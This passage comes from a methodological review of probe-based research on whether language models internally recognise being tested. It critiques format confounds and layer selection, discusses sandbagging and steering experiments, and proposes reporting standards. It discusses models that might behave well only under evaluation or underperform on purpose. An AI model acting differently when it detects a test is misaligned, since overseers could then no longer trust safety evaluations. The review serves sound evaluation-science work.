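Jalal-Kamali left out two steps that would have taken little extra work. A classifier given only the text would show how much of the smaller model's 0.44 can be reached without a neural network. Retraining the probe after the ablation would make the remaining derails easier to interpret. They are hard to interpret now because the model may still hold the same information along other directions, or other factors may lead it to output questions.

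### Probes for being tested

A model that can distinguish a safety test from real use might behave well only during the test. In 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* claimed that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents this distinction internally. Its main probe was again a difference of averages. The researchers took questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", attached the answer "yes" or "no", and subtracted the average activations for one answer from the average for the other.

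They then used this direction to score 400 other prompts, labelled as tests or as real use. At layer 23 the AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The researchers concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and wasn't just relying on spurious correlations.

These baselines are too weak for that conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts and got an AUROC of 0.993. The tests in this dataset are multiple-choice questions and the other prompts are requests from real users, so words like "choices" and "write" distinguish the two. Noël notes that the comparison is unfair, because the classifier was trained on these labels and the probe wasn't. But the result means that any direction related to format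 can score well.

The choice of layer is also a problem. The researchers picked the best of 80 layers using the same 400 prompts, but compared the probe with random directions only at that layer. Noël built a stricter control for the four Qwen models in a similar study. For each question, a coin toss decided which answer counted as "yes", so the resulting direction had no meaning, and Noël then took its best layer. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. For the smallest and largest of the four models, that distance was between 0.15 and 0.22. The Llama probe's 0.316 is higher, so it may well contain a real signal, but Noël didn't run the control on that model.

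The original study also found no sign that the model uses this direction. When instructed to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't rely on this representation when it underperforms.

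Comparisons between models are even more fragile. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 15 models and reported that larger ones had higher scores. Noël wrote 36 versions of the contrasting prompts, with the same tasks but different wording about testing or use, and tried them on four Qwen models of different sizes. Depending on the wording, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. The 15-model finding survived the one correction that Noël could apply to it, for choosing the best layer, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.56.

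### Separating the test from its format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* directly tested whether such probes respond to format. Tests and real requests usually differ in format as well as purpose, so the study added the two missing combinations. For tests in a casual format, it used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. For real use in a test format, it used user requests that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as benchmark questions.

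The ordinary probe trained only on benchmark questions and unaltered user requests, matched for length. The paired probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the probes classified as tests, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts | Correct label | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
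| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Real use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | Real use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The ordinary probe has a balanced accuracy of 99.4% on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, which normalises to 0.99. Over all four kinds, weighted equally, its recall is 49.4% on tests and 52.8% on real use, giving a balanced accuracy of 51.1%, or 0.02 after normalising. Nearly all of the original score therefore came from format. When user requests were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with their structure unchanged, the probe's "test" output stayed at about 0%, which suggests it responds to the layout of a benchmark question rather than its style.

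The paired probe's normalised score over all four kinds is 0.96. This does not establish the study's conclusion that the probe learned the underlying concept. All the real-use prompts came from one collection of user conversations and all the tests came from benchmarks, so the label still coincides with the source. The probe could, for example, be recognising DeepSeek's writing in the rewritten requests.

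In the same study, the paired probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Both are well-known safety benchmarks, so the probe doesn't detect testing in general. A better check would be to train it on some benchmarks and user collections and evaluate it on different ones.

### What defenders of the claim can reply

Someone who thinks models do represent being tested can accept all of this and reply that format is good evidence of a test, since a question with four lettered options usually is one. If a user's request has that format and the model represents it as a test, a probe that outputs "test" correctly identifies the model's representation, even though the prompt didn't come from a test. On this view, the 94.5% isn't clearly an error, and the labels should record how the model represents the prompt.

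*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tried to obtain such labels. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test. The model did so on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5% of HarmBench prompts. When told in the instructions that it was being evaluated, it used the sign on 94.3% of HarmBench prompts. When told that it wasn't, it used the sign on 0.1% of MMLU questions. The sign seems to track whether the model has reason to think it is being tested, and a test-like format is one such reason.

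This supports the reply about format, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the probes. Even the best of the ten predicted the sign only weakly and inconsistently. On one benchmark, the first word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so high probe scores there mean little. The probes were deliberately built without access to the sign, so one trained to predict it might do better.

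The best support for the reply comes from interventions. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, editing one layer had almost no effect, but editing three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once did have an effect. On 200 harmful requests, pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the share of successful attacks, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors produced neither change. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) also found that such edits change how models respond to safety-relevant requests, though the effects differ between models.

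*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* derived the direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in topic, length and style, so format is unlikely to explain it. Adding the direction made three of four models state more often that they were being tested. But the probe's score for a prompt was a poor predictor of whether the model would state this. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of six models it was no higher than the best correlation from random directions.

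*EvalDetectBench* (2026) also mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has spontaneously reasoned about being in an alignment evaluation, which is evidence of test recognition that doesn't depend on a probe. So some models plausibly have a representation of being tested that affects what they do. This differs from the 2025 claim, because editing a direction can show that it affects behaviour without showing that ordinary test prompts activate it.

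One finding that seems to fill this gap is weaker than it looks. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts, even where the rewording made a model's own answers much less accurate. But these prompts came from the same dataset in which word counts score 0.993, and rewording a prompt doesn't change its subject. When the models themselves judged the four kinds of prompt from the format study, the best AUROC was only 0.622.

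### What a probing report should state

Many of these checks were possible only because researchers had published their data and directions. Written descriptions often leave out too much. Noël found 12 ways to implement one published method, all consistent with its description, which differed in details such as the newline character and which tokens to leave out of the average. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, about ten times as much as differences between the models. A report of a probing result should therefore state:

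- what the label means, who or what assigned it, and which sources the examples of each class came from;
- the exact model and prompts, including the chat template, and the layer and token position of the activations;
- how the researchers split the data, and which related examples they kept together;
- the type of probe, its penalty, and how they chose the settings and the layer;
- the number of right and wrong answers in each class, with the formula for any normalised score;
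- the scores on shuffled labels, with the number of shuffles and the choice of layer repeated in each one;
- the scores of a text-only classifier and of the same probe on another network, plus a control task if words or topics recur;
- for any intervention, the direction, layers and strength, the effect of control directions, and the accuracy of a probe retrained after ablation.
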